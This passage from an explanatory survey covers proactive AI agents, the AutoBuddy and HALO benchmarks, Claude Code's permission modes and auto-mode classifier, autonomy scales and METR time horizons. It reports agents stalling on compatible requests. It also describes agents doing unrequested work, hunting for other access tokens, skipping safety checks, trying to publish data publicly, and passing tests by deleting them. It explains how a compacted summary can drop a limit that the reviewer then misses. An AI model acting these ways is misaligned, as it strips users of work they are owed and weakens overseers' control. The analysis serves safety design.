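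GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception. It found nearly every task, more than any other model, but came seventh because it ended 41% of its attempts by asking a question or reporting that it was blocked. The smaller GPT-6 Luna did so in 55%. In one such case, a colleague had emailed an employee asking them to send every unsent invoice with a balance of at least 1,500, and had sent a chat message the same day asking them to send every unsent invoice that was overdue. GPT-6 Luna treated these as conflicting rules, asked which one applied and sent nothing. Chen and colleagues gave it zero because it could have carried out both requests. The requests are compatible as worded, but many careful employees would have checked before sending invoices to customers.

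In terms of Horvitz's rule, the end-to-end score assigns no harm to unwanted action. AutoBuddy carries out only the listed tasks that match real ones, so a false alarm never leads to an action. Grok 4.7 reopened 68 requests per run that somebody had already dealt with, and still came fourth. Claude Haiku 4.5 took on 71 requests that were addressed to colleagues. In a real office, an agent like this would send documents twice and do other people's work, and the people affected would mind. Chen and colleagues report false alarms separately, and anyone choosing a model for an unattended agent should look at those figures before the overall score.

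The benchmark's scores therefore support only the narrower conclusion that good models can now find nearly all the work people have asked for somewhere in their messages, and that doing it correctly is harder. Across the 17 models, raising few false alarms correlated only weakly (0.27) with doing the work well.

Earlier benchmarks cover parts of the same problem. Chen and colleagues consider PROBE the closest. In PROBE, an agent searches a person's data for an unstated bottleneck and selects an action to resolve it, but doesn't have to carry out a long task. ProactiveBench tests whether an agent can judge when to offer help from what a user is doing. In PARE, the agent infers a simulated user's goals from their activity across several apps, and in ProEvent it uses chat messages to keep a timetable up to date.

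### Can agents leave things alone?

AutoBuddy-Bench provides little evidence about restraint, but another study from autumn 2026, *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues), measures it directly. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios about everyday matters such as travel, health and household management. In each, events unfold in a person's email, calendar and other apps, and nobody asks for help. The researchers stopped the story at various points and let the agent look up more information and then send a reminder, prepare something, take an action or leave things alone. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models.

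The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time, and the weakest, GPT-OSS-20B, 30.38%. Of the responses annotators rejected, 61.20% came too early or went too far. The two best models also had the highest rates of taking no action, about 30%. Qwen3.8-27B took no action in fewer than 1% of cases and never failed to act when it should have, but annotators accepted only 55% of its responses.

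An AI system can exceed its permission by adding a few words to a message. In one scenario, the person's stored permission allowed a message containing only the phrase "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent just that phrase. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator marked its message as excessive.

The 61% figure may not apply well outside the study. Pei and colleagues deliberately included moments when it was too early to help, and a test with more of these will produce more premature responses. They acknowledge that their scenarios don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use. Each response also had only one annotator, and people differ in how much unrequested help they like. The comparison between models is more reliable. At the same 623 moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of stepping in was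 29 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, and its acceptance rate was 15 points lower. Annotators welcomed some of its extra help, but the resulting gain was much smaller than the loss from failing to wait.

Models lose credit for asking too much in AutoBuddy and for doing too much in HALO because the two benchmarks set different kinds of tasks. Somebody wants every AutoBuddy task done, so hesitation can only hurt, whereas the right response in HALO is often to wait. OpenClaw's developers appear to worry more about systems doing too much. To explain why only an explicit cancellation ends a standing intent, OpenClaw cites ProEvent's finding that proactive systems frequently do too much and struggle to handle cancelled events.

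### Is any of this initiative?

There is a good case that agents don't start tasks on their own. A person wrote the mandate, and a person set the timer or accepted the software's default. Even in AutoBuddy-Bench, most tasks began with a colleague's request, so the agent found work that somebody else had thought of. In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) use a definition from research on organisations, in which proactive behaviour is self-initiated and undirected, and deliberately departs from a prescribed role. They argue that current agents only choose actions within a task whose goals and success criteria somebody has already assumed. For example, an agent told to keep suppliers paid may find a missing invoice, but it probably won't ask whether the company should be buying from that supplier.

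The argument that an AI system can start a task on its own initiative, even when it works under standing instructions, draws on how we judge people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* compares OpenClaw with a trustee, who has to use judgement and whose duty runs continuously, not only when somebody gives an instruction. Trustees also work under a document that someone else wrote. If a trustee notices a leaking roof and has it repaired before the tenant complains, we would call that initiative, even though the trust deed came first.

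The timer matters least in judging whether an agent started a task itself, because it determines when the agent looks for work and has little to do with what the agent finds. The mandate is a better reason to doubt that the agent made the decision, but only when it is narrow. An owner who wrote "if a service is down, restart it" decided in advance, and the agent only detected that the service was down. An owner who wrote "keep suppliers paid" could not have listed the tasks that would follow, so when the agent writes to a supplier about a late bill, the agent decided to start that task.

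So an agent with a broad mandate shows initiative in choosing tasks, but not in choosing the purposes they serve. Kaur and colleagues want agents to question the task itself as well, within limits. In the organisational research they draw on, initiative is encouraged where people can still correct mistakes, and counts as overreach once it exceeds the authority of the role. An invoice agent could show this stronger initiative by asking whether the company should change suppliers. It would be overreaching if it cancelled the current supplier's contract overnight without authority.

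## How does an agent carry out a task without asking at each step?

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to move the card payment code to a new software library and keep working until all the automated tests pass. The developer adds "don't touch the live database" and goes home. The developer started the task and chose its goal, but the agent may take several hundred actions to carry it out, and nobody will be there to confirm them.

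### One task from start to finish

The agent first searches the project for code that uses the old library. It finds 40 files and writes a plan to convert the checkout page first, then refunds and monthly reports. The plan is only text in the model's context, so the model doesn't have to follow it and can rewrite it if the code doesn't fit the plan.

The agent edits the checkout files and runs the tests, and six fail. The harness adds the error messages to the context, and the model infers from them that the new library counts money in cents, while the old one used euros. It corrects the amounts and reruns the tests, and only one fails. The agent can repeat this cycle for hours without a person, because the error messages give it much of the feedback that a supervisor would.

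Refunds and reports don't depend on each other, so the main agent writes instructions for two sub-agents and hands one task to each. Each sub-agent runs its own loop with its own context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, says that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions in place of a user's message, so whatever the instructions ask for looks authorised. If they don't mention the live database, the sub-agents may never get the information that it is off limits. Some runs involve many such handovers. *Compare Versions*, a copy of Claude Code's release notes, describes a feature that spreads work over tens to hundreds of agents.

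Meanwhile, each command adds to the main agent's context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness eventually has the earlier work summarised and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. On most current models that can hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), Claude Code now compacts by default at about 400,000, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.334* (2026), a Japanese news report on the release of 1 December. Anthropic is introducing the change gradually.

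The run ends when the model outputs a report that all the tests pass instead of a request for another action. Because the model's output determines when the run ends, the run may stop before the work is finished, or the model may have made the tests pass the wrong way, for instance by deleting the last one that failed.

### How a summary loses an instruction

The instruction about the live database could easily disappear during compaction. The summary has to keep what the agent will need next, and after four hours that seems to be the list of converted files, the discovery about cents and the one failing test. The agent hasn't needed the live database so far, so the instruction has never affected its work. The summary might omit it or turn it into "use the test database", which doesn't forbid anything. A second compaction would then work from the first summary and couldn't restore the original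 wording.

If the agent later connects to the live database, it can no longer read the instruction it is breaking. An automated reviewer may also miss the violation. Anthropic explains in its documentation on permission modes that Claude Code's reviewer rereads the conversation at each check and blocks actions the user has ruled out, but that a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. Bugs can also damage a summary. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.331* (2026) reports a fix for one that deleted part of the summary when the text quoted certain markup tags.

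Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold. The harness stores the rule outside the conversation and applies it regardless of what is in the model's context. But a rule may not cover every way a program can reach a database, so it is safer for the developer to keep the live database's password away from the agent.

### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step has an independent 99% chance of success, and the agent never repairs an error. The chance of finishing with no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent finds and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, just as it would if the agent made a tenth as many errors. The chance of finishing with no lasting errors is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

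An agent's steps aren't independent, because they share a context, so one misunderstanding can spoil many of them. Suppose an agent doing 100-step tasks misreads the task at the start of one run in ten and then gets 10% of its steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine runs. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time on average, yet about 90% of runs are free of error, rather than the 37% we would expect if errors were independent. The bad runs contain about ten errors each, and the agent will struggle to repair them because it judges its work by the same misreading that caused them. We therefore can't tell how often long tasks fail from the success rate per step unless we also know how the errors cluster.

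An error also changes what the agent does next. That is usually helpful, as with the cents, but in several of the examples Anthropic gives from its internal incident log, the agent did something dangerous while trying to get past a failure. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. An agent that keeps trying until it fixes a broken test can also go beyond what its user permitted, so asking for confirmation is probably most useful just after something has gone wrong.

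### Where a confirmation can sit

A developer who doesn't want to approve several hundred actions can move the confirmation elsewhere, which changes the decisions left to a person.

| Where the confirmation sits | What the person decides |
|---|---|
| Before every action | Whether this exact command or edit should run |
| Before actions not on an allowed list | What belongs on the list, and each action outside it |
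| Once, for a whole plan | Whether the approach is right |
| At the edge of a closed test environment | What to put inside, and whether an action may reach beyond it |
| With an automated reviewer | Which rules the reviewer applies, and any case it passes back |
| After the fact | Whether to keep, correct or undo the work |
| Nowhere | Which task to give the agent, and what it can reach |

Claude Code offers several of these arrangements as permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* compares. Manual mode comes closest to requiring confirmation of every action, although the agent can read files without asking.

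An allowed list can permit much more than it appears to. The command that runs the tests is fairly predictable, but allowing any Python command permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. If nobody will be present, a developer can choose dontAsk mode, in which the harness refuses any action that would otherwise need confirmation. The developer then decides all permissions in advance.

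In plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user also chooses whether to then check the edits one by one or let the agent continue in auto mode. The shop's developer might notice that the plan leaves out gift cards, but couldn't catch the mistake about cents at this stage because the agent wouldn't have made it yet.

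A sandbox, or closed test environment, restricts what commands can reach, so the agent can work freely inside it. If the shop's sandbox contains a copy of the code and a test database, the agent can't reach the live database, even after the instruction not to touch it has been lost in a summary. The person only has to decide when the agent asks to reach something outside the sandbox, such as a website that hosts the new library.

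Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is suitable if someone can undo it. In acceptEdits mode, Claude Code changes files in the project without asking, and the user can read through the changes later. The agent can also delete files there, so the user needs version control, which keeps earlier copies. Version control can't restore a file that nobody had added to it or undo the sending of an email.

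In bypassPermissions mode, almost everything runs without a check, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Deny rules still apply, and by default the harness also requires confirmation before a command that would delete something as important as the user's home folder.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces the person who confirms actions with a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to OpenAI, a separate reviewer helps because the main agent's job is to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat the need for approval as just another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

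According to Anthropic, the harness checks each action in a fixed order, starting with the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, and a narrow allow rule usually lets it run. Very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python command, don't apply in auto mode, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The harness then approves most reading and edits inside the project folder, except edits to protected files. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. In the payment task, the agent can therefore edit the checkout files without going through the classifier, but the classifier must check a command that changes a database.

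Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. By default, the blocked actions include destroying files that existed before the session, deploying to production and disabling a security test. The list changes over time. In March, Anthropic cited pushing code directly to a project's main branch as an example of a blocked action, but its current documentation lists this as allowed by default.

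The classifier must also judge whether the user asked for the action. One of Anthropic's users told an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared remote copy of the project. The classifier is meant to block this because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. To authorise a dangerous action, a user must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced push would overwrite. The permission covers one action unless the user clearly extends it to future ones.

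In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed the results because hostile instructions usually get in through them, for example from a web page. But the classifier therefore can't tell whether the job number in a delete command came from a search or whether the model made it up.

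The classifier worked in two stages. A quick, deliberately cautious check flagged possibly dangerous actions, and a slower one reasoned about those. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the slower check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. In separate tests on dangerous actions, it also let more through.

When the classifier blocks an action, the harness gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to manual confirmation until the user approves the action in question.

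In a non-interactive run, there may be nobody to ask. The March version ended such a run at the same thresholds. According to Anthropic's documentation, the current version still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. The thresholds therefore no longer stop an unattended agent that keeps trying for a bad result, and the classifier has to catch every attempt.

The classifier also covers sub-agents. It checks the main agent's instruction before a sub-agent starts, then the sub-agent's actions, and finally the sub-agent's work and report. If the classifier finds a problem in this last check, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning attached.

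Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

### From preview to default

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and made it generally available on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At that point Claude Code still asked before most actions by default.

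On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic justified the change partly with its own tests, in which auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did. The default was extended on 25 September to interactive sessions through other companies' cloud services, and on 28 September to every plan and provider for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor (Anthropic, 2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default beyond the coding agent the next week, to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

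Users can still choose another default, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Non-interactive runs start in Manual mode instead, and the harness refuses any action that needs confirmation unless the developer has arranged for its approval beforehand.

Anthropic has kept auto mode as the default since October. Later changes mostly concern what happens when a check produces no result or nobody is available to confirm. A setting added on 6 November blocks an action instead of waiting for the user. Since 4 December, non-interactive runs end with an error if auto mode can't check an action, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026).

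### How Codex differs

OpenAI's Codex relies more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent starts without network access, and the operating system typically limits it to the current project. OpenAI offers three common approval policies, under which the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never asks. In OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, the user answered approval requests by default but could hand eligible ones to a reviewer agent.

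OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer doesn't check routine actions that the sandbox already permits, so it probably won't catch the agent deleting the wrong file inside the project. Anthropic's auto mode can work without a sandbox, so it depends more on its classifier. Codex's reviewer also receives command results, which Anthropic withheld from its classifier. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed in one turn, Codex interrupts the turn.

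### Stops that the agent chooses

In all these arrangements, a person or software checks what the agent is about to do. The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Suppose the payment agent finds two sets of refund rules in the code and can't tell which one the shop still uses. It can ask the developer or pick one. If it picks the wrong one, an automated reviewer would have no reason to object, because using either set involves only harmless edits to project files. Asking could prevent this mistake, but only if the agent notices that it is unsure.

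Developers can make an agent stop less often to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking them, though Claude still does so if the user's prompt explicitly relies on Claude asking questions. In dontAsk mode, the harness blocks the tool Claude uses to ask multiple-choice questions.

A harness can also let an agent continue when its question goes unanswered. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a version of the tool, released on 1 July 2026, that let the agent proceed if it asked for direction and got no reply within 60 seconds. A developer who had stepped away could return to find that the agent had settled the question alone. Anthropic soon made this timeout optional, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*.

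Since 23 September, if Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user about a dangerous deletion in auto mode and nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the command and continues with its other work.

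## How are degrees of autonomy graded?

Claude Code's permission modes run roughly from less autonomy to more, but that order doesn't help to compare a coding agent with a surgical robot or to write one rule for both. Researchers have published more general scales since 1978. These all run from no autonomy to full autonomy, but the levels in between are based on different criteria, so one system can rank near the top of one scale and in the middle of another.

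### From undersea robots to cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their ten-level scale grades how a person and a computer share one decision. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At the next three levels, in the wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the computer:

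- "executes that suggestion if the human approves" (level 5)
- "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" (level 6)
- "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" (level 7)

At level 5, the computer acts only if the person confirms each action. At level 6, it acts if the person doesn't respond before the time runs out, as one version of Claude Code did when it carried on after 60 seconds without an answer. From level 7 upwards, the person can't approve or veto an action beforehand, and the levels differ only in what the computer reports. It informs the person only if asked at level 8, only if it decides to at level 9, and not at all at level 10. A person who hears about a mistake can at least try to undo it.

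Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They therefore graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that reads every invoice and flags the mismatches, but leaves payment to a clerk, is highly automated in the first two functions and much less so in the other two.

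The best-known scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for cars. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car helps with one function and at level 2 with several, but the driver has to stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At level 4 it no longer needs a driver under those conditions, even on standby, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the conditions they cover, so a level 4 taxi in its home city needs no more human involvement than a level 5 car would there.

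### Scales made for AI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade autonomy by the AI's role. At level 0, people use no AI. From level 1 to level 5, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and then an agent. A consultant does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when a person calls on it. An expert leads the interaction, and a person gives guidance or does some subtasks. An agent is fully autonomous.

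*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to grade AI systems by how much of the work they do without oversight from their principal, the person or organisation they act for. At A.1 the system does one automated task alone, and at A.2 a range of them, with the principal ready to step in. At A.3 it does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight or control.

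Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same across the levels, and only the way the agent deals with the user changes.

- **Operator (L1).** The user plans the research. The agent summarises a report or suggests code when the user wants it.
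- **Collaborator (L2).** The two divide a plan between them. When the agent meets a paywall it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any point.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver (L4).** The agent comes to the user only when it is stuck, for example without a password, or needs a signature on something consequential. It picks the report's format itself and asks for a yes.
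- **Observer (L5).** The agent does everything. The user can read its log and press an emergency off switch.

The labels are easy to confuse because the two scales use them differently. Morris and colleagues call the AI a "consultant" at level 2, while Feng and colleagues call the user a "consultant" at level 3. "Collaborator" is level 3 on the first scale and level 2 on the second.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also starts from the driving levels but emphasizes whether the agent can recognize when to hand control to a person. A robot vacuum that cleans alone but needs a person to restart it after a pause is at L2. A surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon when it encounters unexpected bleeding is at L3, because the robot decides when to return control. At L4 the agent runs continuously and people can override it, and at L5 it needs no oversight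 under any conditions.

The OECD's scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, keeps little more than the points on the 1978 scale where the person's role changes: the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no person involved. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also considers the developer's role. Its levels rise as users give less input and developers write less of the code, so its scale is the closest to the distinction between automation and autonomy.

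### One agent, eight grades

Suppose the invoice agent pays ordinary invoices without asking and messages the finance manager after each payment. When it can't resolve a problem, such as a changed bank account, it leaves the invoice unpaid and asks a clerk. The manager can pause it at any time.

| Scale | What it counts | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who approves one action, and who hears about it | 7 of 10 | It pays, then tells the manager |
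| Parasuraman and colleagues | Four functions separately | High on all four | It reads, compares, decides and pays |
| SAE, by analogy | Whether a person stands by, and in what conditions | 4 of 5 | An unpaid invoice can wait until the clerk is free |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 4 of 5 (expert) | It leads, and the clerk does an occasional subtask |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Share of tasks done without oversight | A.3 of A.5 | The clerk makes the critical decisions |
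| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4 of L5 (approver) | People hear a question only when it is stuck |
| Mirsky | Independence, including when to hand over | L3 of L5 | It decides for itself when to call the clerk |
| OECD | Whether an action waits for a person | Medium | It acts unless the manager stops it |

Some of these grades are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.4 fits almost as well as A.3 if we treat a changed bank account as a circumstance outside the agent's range. Their grade also depends on what counts as a task. An agent that only pays suppliers belongs at A.1 if that is one task, but higher if reading, matching, paying and record-keeping are four separate tasks.

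The scales disagree partly because they are applied to different things. The 1978 scale is applied to a single decision, so the agent is at level 7 when it pays an ordinary invoice and at level 5 or below when it asks the clerk about a doubtful one. The newer scales are applied to the whole arrangement, so a single grade has to cover both cases. The numbers are only ranks, so 7 out of 10 on one scale can't be meaningfully compared with 4 out of 5 on another.

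The deeper disagreement is about what it means when an agent asks for help. Suppose the company removes the clerk and tells the agent to settle everything itself, leaving the manager a log and an off switch. Feng and colleagues would now put the agent at L5. But Morris and colleagues say their top level implies a system that acts in an aligned way and knows when to consult people, so an agent that never asks can't qualify. Mirsky also treats knowing when to call somebody as an achievement, and ranks the surgical robot above the vacuum for that reason.

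This also explains why writers disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent repeat a 2025 judgement that nobody yet operates one. Feng and colleagues had already listed two in June 2025: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out research projects. L5 is easy to reach on a scale that considers only whether people are absent, since a developer only has to leave them out.

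### Can a developer simply choose the level?

Feng and colleagues argue that, for a given set of capabilities and surroundings, the level of autonomy is a design decision, which is why the agent in their example never changes. The argument clearly holds for lowering the level. Morris and colleagues point out that even once fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may want a car with no automation for driving lessons and licence tests, for pleasure, or in weather in which the sensors fail.

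Moving to a higher level of autonomy is harder than moving to a lower one. Morris and colleagues think capability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't determine which level people use. They expected the top level to need an AI better than at least 99% of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. This is a prediction about when people could successfully deploy a system at that level, and they could still deploy a less capable one.

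Suppose a company gives the invoice job to a weak model, with full access and nobody to ask. If the agent fails by stopping, a clerk finds 30 unpaid invoices in the morning and pays them by hand, so a person does work the agent was allowed to do alone. If it instead pays the wrong supplier and moves on to the next invoice, it is as autonomous as a strong agent would be but does the work worse. Autonomy is therefore separable from capability when it means what an agent may do without a person, but not when it means how much the agent gets done without one. The first meaning matters more for safety, because paying the wrong supplier is more dangerous than stopping.

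The middle levels of the scale are harder to implement than the ends. A harness can enforce L1 by holding every action until the user approves it, and a developer can produce L5 by giving the agent no way to ask. An L3 or L4 agent has to recognise which decisions need a person, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem, so its level depends partly on the model. In the AutoBuddy tests, GPT-6.1 Sol often stopped to ask, although nobody had designed the agent to consult more with that model and no other model found more of the tasks. How readily a model asks seems to be a separate trait, and a developer who swaps the model can change the agent's level unintentionally.

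### Autonomy certificates

If an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, its developer can declare the level and somebody else can check it. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, perhaps the UK AI Security Institute or the nonprofit METR, would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. The developer would have to renew it if the agent's tools or environment changed.

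One use of autonomy levels is to correct companies' safety frameworks, some of which treat an AI's ability to complete certain tasks alone as a threshold for risk. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that earns money by itself and an L4 agent that fails only because it needs one simple approval. A framework that tests the agents without a user would rate the L4 agent as safer, although any user could give that approval.

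Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent with no help. If it passes on every task, it is L5. If not, the tester adds approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on until it passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. They intend this to measure autonomy separately from capability, but the result still depends on capability because the agent has to reach the pass mark. If the mark is 80%, a weak invoice agent that gets 60% right alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it can consult a clerk is rated L3. If a company then runs that agent overnight with nobody there, it is an L5 agent by Feng and colleagues' own definition, even though it gets two invoices in five wrong. An agent that fails alone and has no way of receiving help would do no better in the later rounds and might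 never get a level.

The method works better for a strong agent designed to wait for approval. The agent stalls when left alone but passes once someone approves, so the method correctly rates it L4. For the weak agent, the tester should record whether it acted without a person and score the quality of its actions separately. The issuing body would also look at how the agent interacts, which might expose the mismatch.

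Adjustable settings also complicate certification. A certificate for Claude Code would have to state the level of its most permissive mode, which would reveal little about its autonomy in Manual mode. The certificate would be more informative for a company whose administrators have locked the mode. Certificates could need constant renewal too. Claude Code went from version 2.1.334 to 2.1.337 in the first four days of December, and one of the changes affected auto mode. Feng and colleagues propose faster renewals after minor updates, but somebody would still have to decide which updates are minor.

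### What a single level hides

Sheridan later had doubts about how people used the 1978 scale. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that others had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman also quotes a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board that called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development plan.

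Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human control to computer automation implies that more of one always means less of the other. He proposes a grid instead, with automation on one axis and human control on the other. A pacemaker has high automation and low human control, while playing the piano involves the reverse. A mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman most favors designs that are high on both, such as surgical robots that let a surgeon make finer incisions.

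The invoice agent can move on this grid without changing its level. If the company caps its payments at €5,000 and blocks payments to accounts that aren't on record, people have more control over the agent but confirm no more of its actions than before. Feng and colleagues' levels are open to this criticism because at higher levels the agent needs its user less and the user also has fewer ways to intervene, though one can change without the other. A coding agent may work all evening without asking a question while its developer can take over at any time. It asks as rarely as an L4 agent but is as open to takeover as an L2 agent. Shneiderman seems right that grading autonomy requires two numbers.

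A single level also hides differences between tasks. An agent may pay invoices without approval but need it to add a supplier. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore grade each function separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a broader profile that grades autonomy alongside efficacy (how much the agent can change, and where), the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. An AI financial adviser that makes trades has more efficacy than one that only recommends them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless, among other conditions, the system's efficacy is contained.

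The argument for using a single number is that people already use one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, cites the driving levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice, and adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels to help sort agents by risk. A regulator could hardly write rules around a dozen grades per product. If there must be one number, it should probably describe the most harmful action the agent can take without confirmation. For the invoice agent, that action is a payment, even if it needs approval for many less harmful actions.

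Most of the scales also grade only what happens after somebody has set the task. An agent that waits for each invoice and one that goes looking for missing bills get the same grade if both then work alone. Some scales touch on initiation. Morris and colleagues' consultant, for example, acts only when called. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's ability to generate its own goals, but under goal complexity, so it doesn't affect the autonomy level. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a "volition" scale that comes closer, running from 0, for a system that depends entirely on prompts, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed activity across contexts. But level 3 is for launching multi-step plans or using tools independently, which an agent may do entirely within a task that a person gave it. The argument that harm comes from actions, so execution is the part to grade, works for a single payment. It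 works less well for an agent with a standing mandate, where nobody knows beforehand how many tasks there will be. A separate grade for who starts the tasks would be easy to add.

Finally, the level can change during a run. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual confirmation after repeated blocks, and a user who picks "allow from now on" raises the level with one keystroke. A type of software can also change level over time. Mirsky puts grammar checkers at L1, where the software changes nothing without approval, but notes that many now correct errors without asking. A certificate deals with this by stating the maximum level, which is the right figure for judging the worst case, but only a record of the run shows whether the agent worked at that level or waited for human approval.

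## How is autonomy measured, and how much do agents have in practice?

The record of a run shows how long an agent worked without a person, but not how long it could have worked alone and still done the job properly. The autonomy people grant a model is easy to confuse with the autonomy it could sustain, partly because researchers often report both as lengths of time. In its February 2026 study of agents in use, Anthropic cited an estimate of nearly five hours for what one of its models could do and a figure of about 42 minutes for the longest stretches of work people gave it, but warned that the two aren't directly comparable.

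### METR's time horizon

The five-hour figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR introduced the measure behind it, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent each task six times and has reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

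As a rough example of the curve, suppose a model has a horizon of five hours and halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. (METR estimates the real steepness from the results.) At five hours the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. At two and a half hours they are 2 to 1, or 67%, and at 75 minutes they are 4 to 1, or 80%. METR also publishes this 80% horizon, which Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* describes as the more useful number for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

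METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not, as many readers assume, how long an agent can run by itself. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent can also run for a very long time on easy work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent that sorts email all year needs only a short horizon.

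A model's chance of success at its 50% time horizon varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can predict the outcome much better than chance.

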